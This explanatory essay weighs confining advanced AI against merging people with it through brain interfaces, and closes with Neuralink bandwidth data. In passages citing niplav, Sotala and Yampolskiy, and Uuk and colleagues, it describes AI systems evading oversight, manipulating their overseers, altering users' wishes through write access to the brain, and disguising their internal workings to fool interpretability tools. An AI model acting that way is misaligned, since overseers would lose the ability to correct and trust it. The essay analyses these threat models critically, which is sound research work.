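# Merging with AI or keeping it at a distance: two strategies for controlling advanced AI

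## Two ways to keep people in control of advanced AI

Researchers and engineers have proposed two strategies for keeping people in control of artificial intelligence (AI) that may come to outperform them. The first keeps the AI at a distance, on servers that one or a few organisations control. Users reach it only through a service, and overseers can monitor it, restrict it or switch it off. Such an AI is a remote centralised system, and in 2026 several developers kept some of their strongest models under a strict version of this arrangement. The second strategy, integration, brings the AI as close to its users as possible through always-on assistants, wearable devices or electrodes in the brain, so that people think and act with it continuously. Some advocates expect integration to end in a merge, in which human and AI would act as one agent.

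Both strategies address the "control problem", which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as how people can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at nearly every mental task. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By that definition, people can lose control even to fairly modest systems that never seize it, if those systems disrupt what people are trying to do enough. The paper also argues that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A company may firmly control a chatbot while the person who depends on it has very little control, and a driver who lets a navigation app pick the route still decides where to go.

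*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system evades or resists human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors have done so, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to step in. Guarded servers mainly defend against active loss. Advocates of integration fear that people will fall behind, which is closer to passive loss, but letting a constant assistant make more and more of the day's decisions also seems likely to cause it.

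Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties of AI systems that could make active loss possible, including strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which describes its quality and direction and is not a probability. None of the studies gave strong reason to expect its results to hold outside an artificial test. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can learn little from the rating about the systems of 2026. The review also left out passive loss, the kind to which integration is most relevant.

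### Alignment, oversight and brain interfaces

Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers or users intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition that covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but researchers mostly work on behaviour alone because they do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Oversight is the power of people outside the system to inspect, restrict, correct and stop it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar idea, controllability, which is humans' ability to steer, constrain and override an AI.

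An AI system can have either alignment or control without the other. Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, while strong enough safety measures might control an unaligned one. *Against Coercion* (2026) reverses the relation, treating control as only one way to secure alignment. If developers could guarantee alignment, it would matter much less where an AI ran and who monitored it. But they cannot, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists alignment as an open scientific problem.

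Alignment is also always to somebody, so a system can do exactly what its developer intends and still work against the person using it. In *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI for "intellectual augmentation", Erler and Müller (2025) give the example of an AI advisor whose maker has programmed it to nudge users towards choices that profit the maker. Oversight by the company would not help the user, because the company is causing the problem.

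A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to interpret, stimulates the brain, or does both. Erler and Müller divide BCIs into invasive ones, which use surgically implanted electrodes, and non-invasive ones, which work from outside the skull. For instance, electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Implants give a sharper signal but carry risks of infection, bleeding and brain damage.

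A brain recording must be interpreted by a decoder, a program that estimates what the person intends or is saying inwardly, such as "move the cursor left". Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) note in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts and that decoding requires considerable cooperation and training from the user. Read access is the ability to record brain activity, and write access is the ability to change it by stimulation. Some devices have only one of these. A headband that tracks sleep may only read, while deep brain stimulation, an existing treatment for symptoms of Parkinson's disease and depression (Smedley, 2025), can work by writing alone.

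### Degrees of coupling

Coupling means how much information passes between a person and an AI, how often, and how easily the person can stop. The loosest coupling is an occasional chat in which someone types a question, reads the answer and closes the page. The AI receives only what the person chose to write.

The next is a constant assistant, which stays on through the day and offers help without being asked. Siri and Alexa are early and rather limited examples. Erler and Müller describe a far more ambitious proposal from the philosophical literature, a moral advisor that would continuously monitor a person's physiology, mental states and surroundings, warn of likely bias and suggest what to do.

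Wearables add sensors on the body. Some schools in China have tried BrainCo's EEG headband, which is meant to show teachers how attentive their pupils are, although critics doubt that such headsets measure attention reliably. Meta's wristband detects the electrical activity that nerve signals produce in the forearm muscles and turns slight movements into commands, without recording the brain.

The next step is BCIs that read, which let a paralysed person move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to, followed by BCIs that both read and write. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of research on the activity of large groups of neurons, describes interfaces that decode intended movement while stimulating the area of the brain that handles touch. In a 2021 experiment it cites, the artificial sense of touch improved one paralysed person's control of a robotic arm. The decoder and the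 user's brain activity adapt to each other during use, a process researchers still understand poorly.

The order is rough because connections that carry more information are not always harder to break off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite two consumer sleep devices, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, that monitor EEG and respond with sounds designed to alter brain activity. These devices work in both directions, but they need no surgery and, unlike an implant, can be taken off in a second.

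The more closely a person and a machine are coupled, the more the machine has to interpret. In a chat, the person gives an order in words. A constant assistant has to guess what the person would want, and a decoder has to infer the order itself from a noisy signal. Uuk and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describe a trade-off in which a system with more freedom to interpret a request is less likely to follow a bad instruction to the letter but is harder to predict and steer. Closer coupling runs into this trade-off even when every part works as designed.

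### How close the AI is, and who runs it

How closely a person is coupled to an AI is a separate question from who runs it and can stop it. The terms "merging" and "keeping it at a distance" conflate the two by suggesting a single scale. For example, a person may use an assistant through an earpiece all day while a company runs it on servers a thousand miles away.

Brain implants show that even the tightest coupling between a person and a machine doesn't determine who runs the software. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) notes that the computing for an implant can take place on the implant itself, on a hub the patient wears, on a phone or in the cloud. The table gives one example of each combination of coupling and control.

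| | An organisation runs it on its servers | It runs on the user's own device |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | A chatbot on a website | An open-weight model on one's own computer |
| **Close coupling** | A companion or headset whose model runs in a data centre | An implant with its own decoder |

Open weights are model parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download and run. Users can switch off their copies at any time or keep them without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot recall the model. Publishing weights therefore gives individuals more control but weakens collective oversight, which fits Chin and colleagues' point that control is always relative to who has it.

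*An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface with Low-Latency On-Device AI* (2026) presents a working proof of concept for the implant, a neural interface built around a small microcontroller that records, decodes and stimulates without an outside computer. Its two decoders estimate fingertip speed from neural firing. In a separate test, the interface responded to a detected spike with stimulation in about 189 microseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than through a PC. Speed is a practical reason for putting the decoder close to the brain. According to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication*, an implant that records and stimulates in a closed loop has to complete the loop in under 10 milliseconds, and a round trip to a distant data centre can easily take longer.

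Running the decoder on the device does not guarantee that the user is in control. The manufacturer may keep the only means of updating it, or may connect it to a language model on remote servers. The lower left cell of the table therefore deserves the most attention. A companion or headset in that cell belongs to both strategies, because the person is tightly coupled to it and the organisation running the service can monitor, change or withdraw it. This may combine the protections of the two strategies or their dangers, depending on the case.

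### Merging and confinement in the same survey

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. It sorts them into actions for society, external constraints on an AGI, and internal constraints that designers would build into it. The societal actions include regulating research, giving it up, and enhancing human capabilities by merging with machines. Confinement, an external constraint, means keeping the AGI in a closed environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation.

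Sotala and Yampolskiy say in their survey that the best course may combine several proposals, so changing people by merging them with AI need not compete with restricting the AI itself. Their shortlist of the most promising ideas for the medium term includes both, along with regulation, "oracles" that only answer questions, and motivations that would make an AGI easier to control. For the long term, they put more hope in AIs that learn human values or have a human-like architecture.

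They treat neither idea as a solution. Confinement might hold a system of limited intelligence, and they think it is worth having as a first line of defence, but they report a consensus that external constraints are useless against a truly superintelligent system. A box that let nothing out would be useless because nobody could observe the system inside, but the system could use any output to manipulate the people outside. Enhancement could reduce the head start of AGIs while others developed safe ones.

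Sotala and Yampolskiy found uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, the most promising form of enhancement. They expected people with partly biological brains to be held back by the speed of the biological part, so their verdict on merging gives only weak support to headbands and implants. The confinement they had in mind is also much stricter than that of a commercial service with millions of users. The survey is based on arguments and contains no measurements of either approach, because there was nothing yet to measure.

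Researchers have continued to study integration since then. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) models brain interfaces, laboratory-grown brain tissue and a hybrid of the two as ways for people to counter the rapid progress of AI. In the model, the tissue is associated with a risk to personal identity, and the interfaces with doubt about whether the user's consent is authentic. The paper favours the hybrid as a balance between these two risks, but this is a scenario exercise and no one has tried the hybrid.

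### Four questions

Four questions are more useful for judging whether people stay in control than the labels "close" and "distant," which don't settle the matter. The questions apply to laws and products as well as to proposals.

1. Who can stop or change the system? There may be several answers, since a developer, a government, a clinic and a user can each hold a different switch, and the user may hold none.

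2. What does the user lose without it? The loss may be a small convenience or the ability to speak. It matters for oversight too: Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI on which people had come to rely might become impossible to reset, even if it never left its box.

3. What does it learn about the user? Smedley notes that ordinary headbands and headphones already collect neural data, which is information recorded from a person's nervous system or inferred from such a recording, and that it can reveal emotions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that users have no easy way to see how a system interprets their brain signals.

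4. Does the user's judgment remain their own? Manipulation, influence that works around a person's judgment, is one way to lose it. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the UN agency's recommendation calls for a ban on using neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes. Absorption is a quieter way: the person remains formally part of a human-AI pair but no longer contributes to its decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy recount an early worry of this sort about APACHE, a program that advised doctors, whose recommendations might in time become so hard to challenge that it would in effect dictate treatment. Integration has a particular difficulty here. Erler and Müller list the conditions under which the philosopher Andy Clark would count an outside resource as part of someone's mind, and one of them is that the person accepts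 what it supplies more or less automatically. An assistant that met this condition would be part of its user in Clark's sense, and its user would have largely stopped checking it.

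## The proposal to merge with AI

The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider and others were speculating about "man-computer symbiosis" in the mid-twentieth century, according to a 2017 article in The Conversation. By 2001 some writers were recommending a much closer symbiosis, a physical link between brain and computer, so that AI would not leave people behind.

### From Kurzweil to Merge Labs

The physicist Stephen Hawking had suggested two ways for people to keep up with computers: genetic engineering, and a direct connection between brain and computer, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) called genetic engineering hopeless. A genetically engineered generation would take too long to grow up, and a brain built from DNA would still be slow, since electronic circuits were already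 about 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons. Kurzweil had recommended a direct connection for years. He proposed that microscopic robots called nanobots would enter the brain without surgery and communicate wirelessly with neurons throughout it.

Kurzweil has since predicted that computers will reach human intelligence by 2029 and that nanobots will link the human neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s, according to Entrepreneur. The publisher of a later book by Kurzweil advertises a millionfold increase in intelligence by 2045.

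Elon Musk explained his version of the proposal to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), an essay on Musk's new brain-implant company. Musk had tried to warn people about AI but concluded that nobody was going to stop building it. He feared that a small group would monopolise it or that the AI itself would escape control. He proposed giving the brain a "tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system, which Urban associates with urges and feelings, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. Electrodes would connect each user to a customised AI in the cloud, and users would experience its ideas as their own. In Musk's account, people who stayed separate would be useless or, at best, something like house cats.

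Musk's case rests mostly on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between person and machine. He argued that someone typing on a phone with two thumbs is so slow that the AI would go ahead without them, and that a more separate AI would be more likely to turn on people. He imagined billions of people, each closely linked to an AI, deciding about the future together.

In *The Merge*, a blog post from the same year, Sam Altman argued that merging had already begun with phones, social media feeds and search engines. He wrote that it might continue with electrodes, or that people might simply become close friends with a chatbot. He thought a merge was probably the best case for humanity, and that the alternative was to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, the small program that starts a bigger one and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With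 AI Has Already Begun*, adds that Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 about a "full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains to the cloud, and said he would love that.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to work on the idea. The company launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI (which Altman runs), Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell, Observer reported. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* cites press reports that valued it at roughly $850 million. Two of the other founders, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, came from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that had used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries. A third founder of Forest Neurotech, Will Biederman, now runs a rival, Bridge Neurotech, which wants to sell a wearable ultrasound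 device. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) notes that Merge Labs has not said which medical or commercial uses it plans. The company says it will connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue.

In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI explained its investment by saying that technology becomes more useful when people can express what they want more directly, and that brain interfaces would offer anyone a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI will help Merge Labs build scientific models, and it expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy signals. These are reasons to want a better interface, but OpenAI did not claim that the interface would keep people in control of superintelligent AI or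 prevent a conflict with it. Those claims still rest on what Kurzweil, Musk and Altman wrote earlier. They mixed together at least four arguments, which are easier to judge separately.

### Keeping pace with AI

The oldest of the four is about ability.

1. People will lose control of AI if it becomes far more capable than they are.
2. A direct connection would let people use a computer's abilities as their own.
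3. Connected people would therefore improve as fast as computers do.
4. So connected people would keep control.

Kurzweil himself doubted that the third step would hold for long. In his reply to Hawking, he conceded that direct connection would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of this century. His reason, which he credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec, was that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Hugo de Garis concluded that if the biological part is insignificant, the hybrid hardly differs from an ordinary AGI and there is no point in merging.

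A crude example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a brain and a computer start with equal ability, the computer's ability doubles every year, and the pair's ability is the sum of the two. After ten years, the brain supplies about 0.1% of the total. The pair has kept pace with AI, but the person may have been absorbed, with nothing left to decide.

This concession is a smaller problem for Kurzweil than for Musk. Kurzweil regards machine intelligence as a product of human intelligence and the next step of a civilisation made up of both, so he thinks something human continues even if the biological part becomes trivial. Musk wanted the decisions of living people to keep mattering, and the concession seriously undermines that aim.

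*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* formalizes the same limit. It assumes that whatever makes consent a person's own has to happen in the brain, which has a fixed capacity Φ_H. The brain also has to manage the information passing to and from the machine, so this flow, I_flow, cannot exceed Φ_H. The paper models the amount of decision-making a person can authentically consent to as g(Φ_H, I_flow), which rises with both quantities. That amount can therefore never exceed g(Φ_H, Φ_H), however powerful the machine becomes. AI's ability grows exponentially in the model, so it eventually passes any fixed limit. The result depends on these assumptions, and a defender of merging has to reject one of them.

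Some defenders reject the idea that only the original brain can count as the person. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a prosthetic extension that would use the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually integrate with it. Someone extended this way might stay roughly human and keep their original values, and the human part of the hybrid would grow along with the rest. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently could instead produce what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values". In the formal model, laboratory-grown brain tissue does the same job as the prosthetic extension and raises the ceiling on consent, at some risk to the user's identity.

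This seems to be the best reply to de Garis, but it has two weaknesses. First, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that thinking faster would require upgrading nearly all of the brain's machinery. Anyone who could build such a "whole brain prosthesis" could build a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside a skull. The second weakness is competition. Bostrom has also speculated that people might hand over many of their skills to external modules that changed their values, and gain enough of an advantage to outcompete those who refused. A brain-like extension would preserve its owner's values partly by doing without such modules, so its owner could be among those outcompeted.

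Estimates also differ widely on how long people connected to AI could keep up with it. Kurzweil allowed decades, while Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows a few weeks or months after AGI arrives. Shulman expects AI research to then improve AI rapidly while human brains stay much the same, so that a human-AI cyborg would soon be an AI system for all practical purposes. Kurzweil was extrapolating steady exponential growth. Their estimates differ because of this disagreement about AI research, which experiments on brain interfaces cannot settle.

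Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a halt to AI research and development, reject the attempt to keep up with AI in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online material for their 2025 book. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but even with a twenty-year head start, nobody would build one before the car or at about the same time. The analogy shows that the first argument depends on the order in which technologies arrive, though it proves nothing about brains. Anyone using that argument has to show that powerful interfaces will come first, which none of the three advocates did.

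### An AI that is part of its user

Musk's main argument is about whose ends the AI would serve, and it could survive even if people fell behind.

1. An AI endangers people when it is a separate agent with ends of its own.
2. With a fast enough connection, the AI becomes part of its user, as the limbic system and the cortex are parts of one person.
3. A part of a person serves that person's ends.
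4. So an AI with a fast enough connection to its user would not endanger that user.

Musk supported the second step mainly by describing how the connection would feel. A person whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it", just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the hunger to the limbic system. Urban understood this one night but no longer did the next day, and he kept returning to the thought that he would only be communicating with something else.

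Even if users felt this way, the feeling would not show whose ends the AI served. A person can mistake an idea for their own when it came from a system with a quite different objective. Musk's layer would connect its user to an AI in the cloud, so it would probably be a remote centralised system coupled unusually closely to the user. Erler and Müller's profit-seeking advisor would be more dangerous in this form, because users would not notice that they were receiving advice.

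In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav points out that the comparison to the limbic system is flawed because a superintelligent AI might be a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex, with different goals, whereas the limbic system is not. niplav also looked for a clear public explanation of what merging would consist of and how it would make AI safe, but found none, even though Musk had founded a company on the idea. Altman uses the word "merge" for anything from friendship with a chatbot to uploading, which suggests that it has no settled meaning even among its advocates.

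niplav tries to fill the gap with three more definite designs. In the first, the human supplies values. The AI presents possible outcomes, the human's brain signals show how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to reach the best. In the second, the human supplies some of the thinking, for instance by taking over long-term planning if that is where an AI is most likely to go wrong. In the third, the human can overwrite what the AI is about to do. Each design gives a person a real job inside an AI system. But none of them makes the AI's ends the same as the person's simply by connecting the two, so the third step of Musk's argument has no support apart from the analogy.

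The connection would also create a new danger, because an AI needs write access to the brain to make its ideas appear in someone's mind as thoughts. People who hope to confine a dangerous AI usually rely on it having no direct way to act in the world. niplav argues that write access would make it easier for such an AI to take over a person and use them to get more computers or copies of itself. Humans have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but no comparable experience of resisting direct attacks on their neurons.

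Write access can change what people want, at least crudely. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers directed ultrasound at the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain, in patients with severe opioid addiction. After a single 20-minute session, the patients craved drugs less for up to 90 days. This treatment is far from inserting a chosen thought, but it suggests that a device can shift a person's motives for months without electrodes or a detailed understanding of thought. Ultrasound is among the methods Merge Labs plans to use.

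One safeguard is to limit how much the AI can write to the brain, or to allow it only to read. niplav doubts that a narrow channel would be safe, because the brain is not modular and a few bits sent to one region might affect others. A narrower channel is also less useful. Read-only access would prevent this kind of takeover, though the AI could still learn a lot about human psychology. Read-only access would also rule out the tertiary layer, because an AI that can only read cannot supply thoughts.

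Shulman adds that merging with AI is dangerous before developers have solved alignment and mostly unnecessary afterwards. On this view, nobody should give an advanced AI read and write access to human brains if they do not trust it, and an AI that was really trying to help would understand very well what people told it in ordinary speech.

### One team instead of two species

Altman's argument was about conflict.

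1. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict.
2. If humans and AI merge, they form one team whose members all care about each other's well-being.
3. So a merge removes the reason for the conflict.

The second step assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. A team whose members care about each other describes humans living with aligned AI well, but connecting brains to computers does not by itself make either side care about the other. Belonging to the same species has not stopped people from fighting each other throughout history.

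niplav argues that a misaligned AI would have a reason to get rid of its human partner. An AI that tries to achieve some goal as fully as possible will do worse if somebody can interfere with its actions or change its goal, and this is true of almost any goal. The AI would not need to be hostile. The human's veto would be an obstacle, and a stronger veto would be a bigger one. With write access the AI might not even have to remove the person, since it could leave the veto in place and weaken the wish to use it. From outside, such a pair would look like a successful merge.

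This objection applies to maximisers, AI systems that pursue a goal without limit, and niplav says the essay assumes AI systems will be maximisers. The systems people build may not be, so the objection does not show that every merge would fail. But it does mean a merge cannot replace alignment, because the human partner is safe only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser.

Competition could push people out even if the AI had no goals at all. Once the AI surpasses the human at most of the relevant tasks, the human becomes the limit on what the pair can do. niplav expects that such pairs might then lose to systems with no human in them. The Conversation's article similarly argued against Musk in 2017 that people may be useful in a brain-machine system at first, but that there is less reason to include them as the machines improve.

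Altman's evidence that the merge has begun also weakens his case for it, because it describes people who have already lost control to technology. He wrote that phones control people, that feeds determine how they feel and that search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms and had been badly addicted to the internet.

Where Altman pictured a single team, Musk wanted so many people to have powerful AI that no one person could dominate the rest. He compared this to a world in which everyone comes from Superman's home planet. This would not require everyone to care about everyone else, since rivals can keep each other in check. But it works only if nearly everyone has access and the AIs are independent of each other. Torres expects that rich technologists would never let most people join. In that case a merge would produce two groups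 with very unequal power, which Altman wanted to avoid. The AIs would not be independent if billions of people's tertiary layers all ran on one company's model, and those people could do little to check that company or a fault in the model.

People who would rather not merge with AI might also have little choice. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that technology investors and entrepreneurs expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to benefit from AI. Someone who has to merge to keep a job can hardly threaten to withdraw, and so loses one of the simplest forms of control.

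### A faster interface for supervisors

The most modest argument does not require an AI to become part of anyone.

1. How well people can supervise an AI, and how well it can learn their values, depends on how much information passes between them.
2. A brain interface would let more information pass.
3. So a brain interface would improve supervision and the learning of values.

niplav gives several ways in which this might work. Supervisors might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice if it tried to hide something. They might judge many more proposed outcomes in a day, or become better at interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Better access to living brains might also help neuroscientists find out how people represent what they value, although niplav thinks it unlikely that the brain keeps its final goals separate from its habits and plans in a form that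 an AI could use.

Several writers doubt that communication is what limits supervisors. Bostrom noted that the human retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. He thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body, without the risks of surgery. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that screens already put information from the internet into people's heads. To improve on reading, an interface would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are still far from knowing the "data format" in which the brain stores them.

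Musk could reply that he was complaining mostly about output, which depends on slow thumbs and which the retina doesn't help. This is fair, and output could probably be improved. But supervisors spend much of their time reading and thinking, and Shulman believes that human thinking speed is the real bottleneck. It is also uncertain how fast the new interfaces will be. The ultrasound methods that Avvenire describes detect neurons firing only indirectly, through the changes in blood flow that follow. These changes are slow, which makes it hard to build a responsive interface. Researchers have already measured much of the performance of implanted electrodes.

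When Urban objected that a computer would still think far faster than a person with an interface, Musk answered that an increase of several orders of magnitude would help and was at least "directionally correct". This raises the question of how much such an increase would help.

### How long a speed-up lasts

niplav's central objection is that a brain interface offers only a constant factor. If it makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage is gone as soon as the AI becomes twice as big, fast or intelligent. This is simple enough to calculate.

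Suppose that supervisors can only just check all the work an AI does, and that an interface then makes them k times faster. Suppose also that the amount of work to check doubles every T months. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T), and the supervisors fall behind again when this factor reaches k. Solving 2^(t/T) = k for t gives

t = T × log₂(k).

If the work doubles every 4 months, a twofold gain lasts 4 months and a tenfold gain lasts about 13. The table gives the results in months for other values.

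| Gain in supervisors' speed (k) | Work doubles every 4 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 times | 13 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 times | 27 | 80 | 159 |

Because of the logarithm, a bigger speed-up adds little time. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold gain would be extremely hard to engineer, yet it adds only another 13 months in the first column. Slower growth in the work helps in direct proportion and requires no brain surgery. If the doubling time rises from 4 months to 12, every gain lasts three times as long.

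When the time is up, the supervisors can still check k times as much work as they could without the interface, but they are again barely keeping up. From then on, the unchecked share of the work grows.

The k in the formula is the speed of the whole job of supervision, but an interface speeds up only the communication. If supervisors spend half their time communicating and half thinking, even an instantaneous interface makes them only twice as fast. If communication takes a fifth of their time, they become at most 1.25 times as fast, and that gain lasts about five weeks when the work doubles every 4 months. For a tenfold gain, communication would have to take up at least nine tenths of the job. If Shulman is right about thinking speed, the realistic values of k are close to the smallest in the table or below them.

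The calculation also assumes that the gain comes once, that the work grows at a steady rate, that people have to check all of it, and that the interface has no effect on AI development. Changing any of these changes the answer:

- The interface might keep improving. If the supervisors' speed doubled at once and then doubled again every 8 months, while the work doubled every 4, the gain would last 8 months instead of 4. It would last indefinitely only if their speed doubled at least as often as the work did.
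- AI progress might slow down or stop. If the work levelled off before it had grown by a factor of k, the gain would be permanent.
- Supervisors might not have to check everything. They could check a sample, or let other AI systems do the first round. This may well be the most practical way out, but then people have to trust the sample or the other systems, and a brain interface contributes little to either.
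- AI developers might use the interface too. niplav sees no reason to expect that people working on alignment would get better access than people working to make AI more capable. If it shortened the doubling time from 4 months to 3, a twofold gain would last 3 months.

The formula treats supervision as a quantity of work, so it overstates how much the interface would help. A supervisor who cannot recognise a deceptive plan will miss it at any speed. niplav adds that an AI which understood its supervisors and their tools well enough might arrange its internal workings so that the tools showed the supervisors something designed to manipulate them. Faster reading would not help with this either.

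niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, still came away somewhat more favourable to brain interfaces, and estimated that the exercise had raised the expected value of researching them for alignment by a factor of about 1.5. The constant factor was the main reason for not taking them seriously as a solution.

### Augmentation to buy time

A temporary advantage may still be useful if it comes at the right moment. Shulman thinks any benefit from augmentation would come mainly from better initial decisions, such as aligning the first AGI successfully, rather than from staying competitive with later ones. Four months of better supervision might be very valuable if a developer were deciding during that time whether to trust a new system. The constant-factor objection does not apply to this argument, which does not depend on the gain lasting.

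Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position, though they consider the attempt to keep pace doomed. In their If Anyone Builds It answer, they say humanity should be augmenting people anyway, because smarter humans might find a way out of the problem. Shulman suggests a narrower use for BCIs. If a device could reveal whether someone was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders might use it to verify each other's sincerity about an AGI treaty. The device would read the leaders' brains without needing to connect them to an autonomous AI.

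Making people cleverer could also make matters worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that people who are better at solving problems can more easily develop dangerous technologies, and that their motives may need improving too. niplav raises the possibility of reserving the best interfaces for organisations that care about alignment. This might help, but a company would have to turn away most of its customers, and Merge Labs has promised something accessible to anyone.

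Timing is a more immediate problem. Shulman's argument requires augmentation at scale before AGI, and he doubts that the available methods will achieve much by then. In 2017 Musk thought that people without disabilities would be able to use a brain interface in about 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. That period ends in 2027. As of October 2026, about a hundred people have received an implanted BCI in clinical trials, according to Infobae, at least 21 of them from Neuralink. Merge Labs says it is thinking in "decades rather than years", and Avvenire reports that solid results are realistically more than ten years away. An interface on that schedule could help with the first decisions about AGI only if AGI took at least as long to arrive.

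## What brain implants can carry today

An accident at a lake in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down. For years he worked a tablet with a stylus held in his mouth. A caregiver had to put the stylus in place, and he couldn't speak normally while using it. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink. His results and those of other users can be used to check how much bandwidth a brain interface adds.

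### From the motor cortex to a cursor

According to Ashlee Vance's profile in Life magazine, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a brain region that controls voluntary movement. When Arbaugh intends a movement, neurons there fire in patterns that vary with the intended direction. The electrodes pick up this firing, and the implant sends the signal wirelessly to a computer. A decoder then estimates which way he wants to move the cursor and whether he wants to click. Arbaugh watches the cursor and corrects it, as anyone does with a mouse. He uses the implant only for read access, so he still takes in what is on the screen through his eyes.

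According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second for cursor control in his first research session, which the company called a world record for a brain-computer interface. He later reached 8.0, while Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. He played chess and Civilization VI, sometimes lying in bed, and used the implant for 69 hours in one week. These are the company's own figures for a single participant.

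In the weeks after surgery, several threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain, which left fewer electrodes able to record. His best daily speed score, which had climbed from about 4 to about 8, fell for a time to about 2. He said that 85% of the wires had detached, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. When he asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace the implant, its medical team preferred to gather more information and avoid another brain operation.

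Neuralink changed the software instead. Its engineers made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined signals of groups of neurons, improved the decoder and reworked the user interface, and his score climbed back to about 8. If Arbaugh's figure is right, 15% of the wires were enough to match his earlier best, so the number of electrodes probably did not limit his speed, at least for moving a cursor. Arbaugh could stop using his implant, but he depended on Neuralink, which monitors its performance remotely, to rewrite the decoder.

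For the second recipient, Alex, the surgical team reduced brain movement during the operation and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on Alex reported no retraction about a month after surgery. Alex controlled a cursor within five minutes of first connecting the device, and on the second day he used engineering software to design a mount for its charger.

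### How to count the bits

The scores come from a task in which the user has to click on whichever square of a grid is marked as the target. The formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) / seconds,

where N is the number of squares. The logarithm gives the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one square. The formula subtracts 1 from N because it treats the grid like a keyboard, on which one key has to delete mistakes. It subtracts wrong selections because each would cost another selection to undo.

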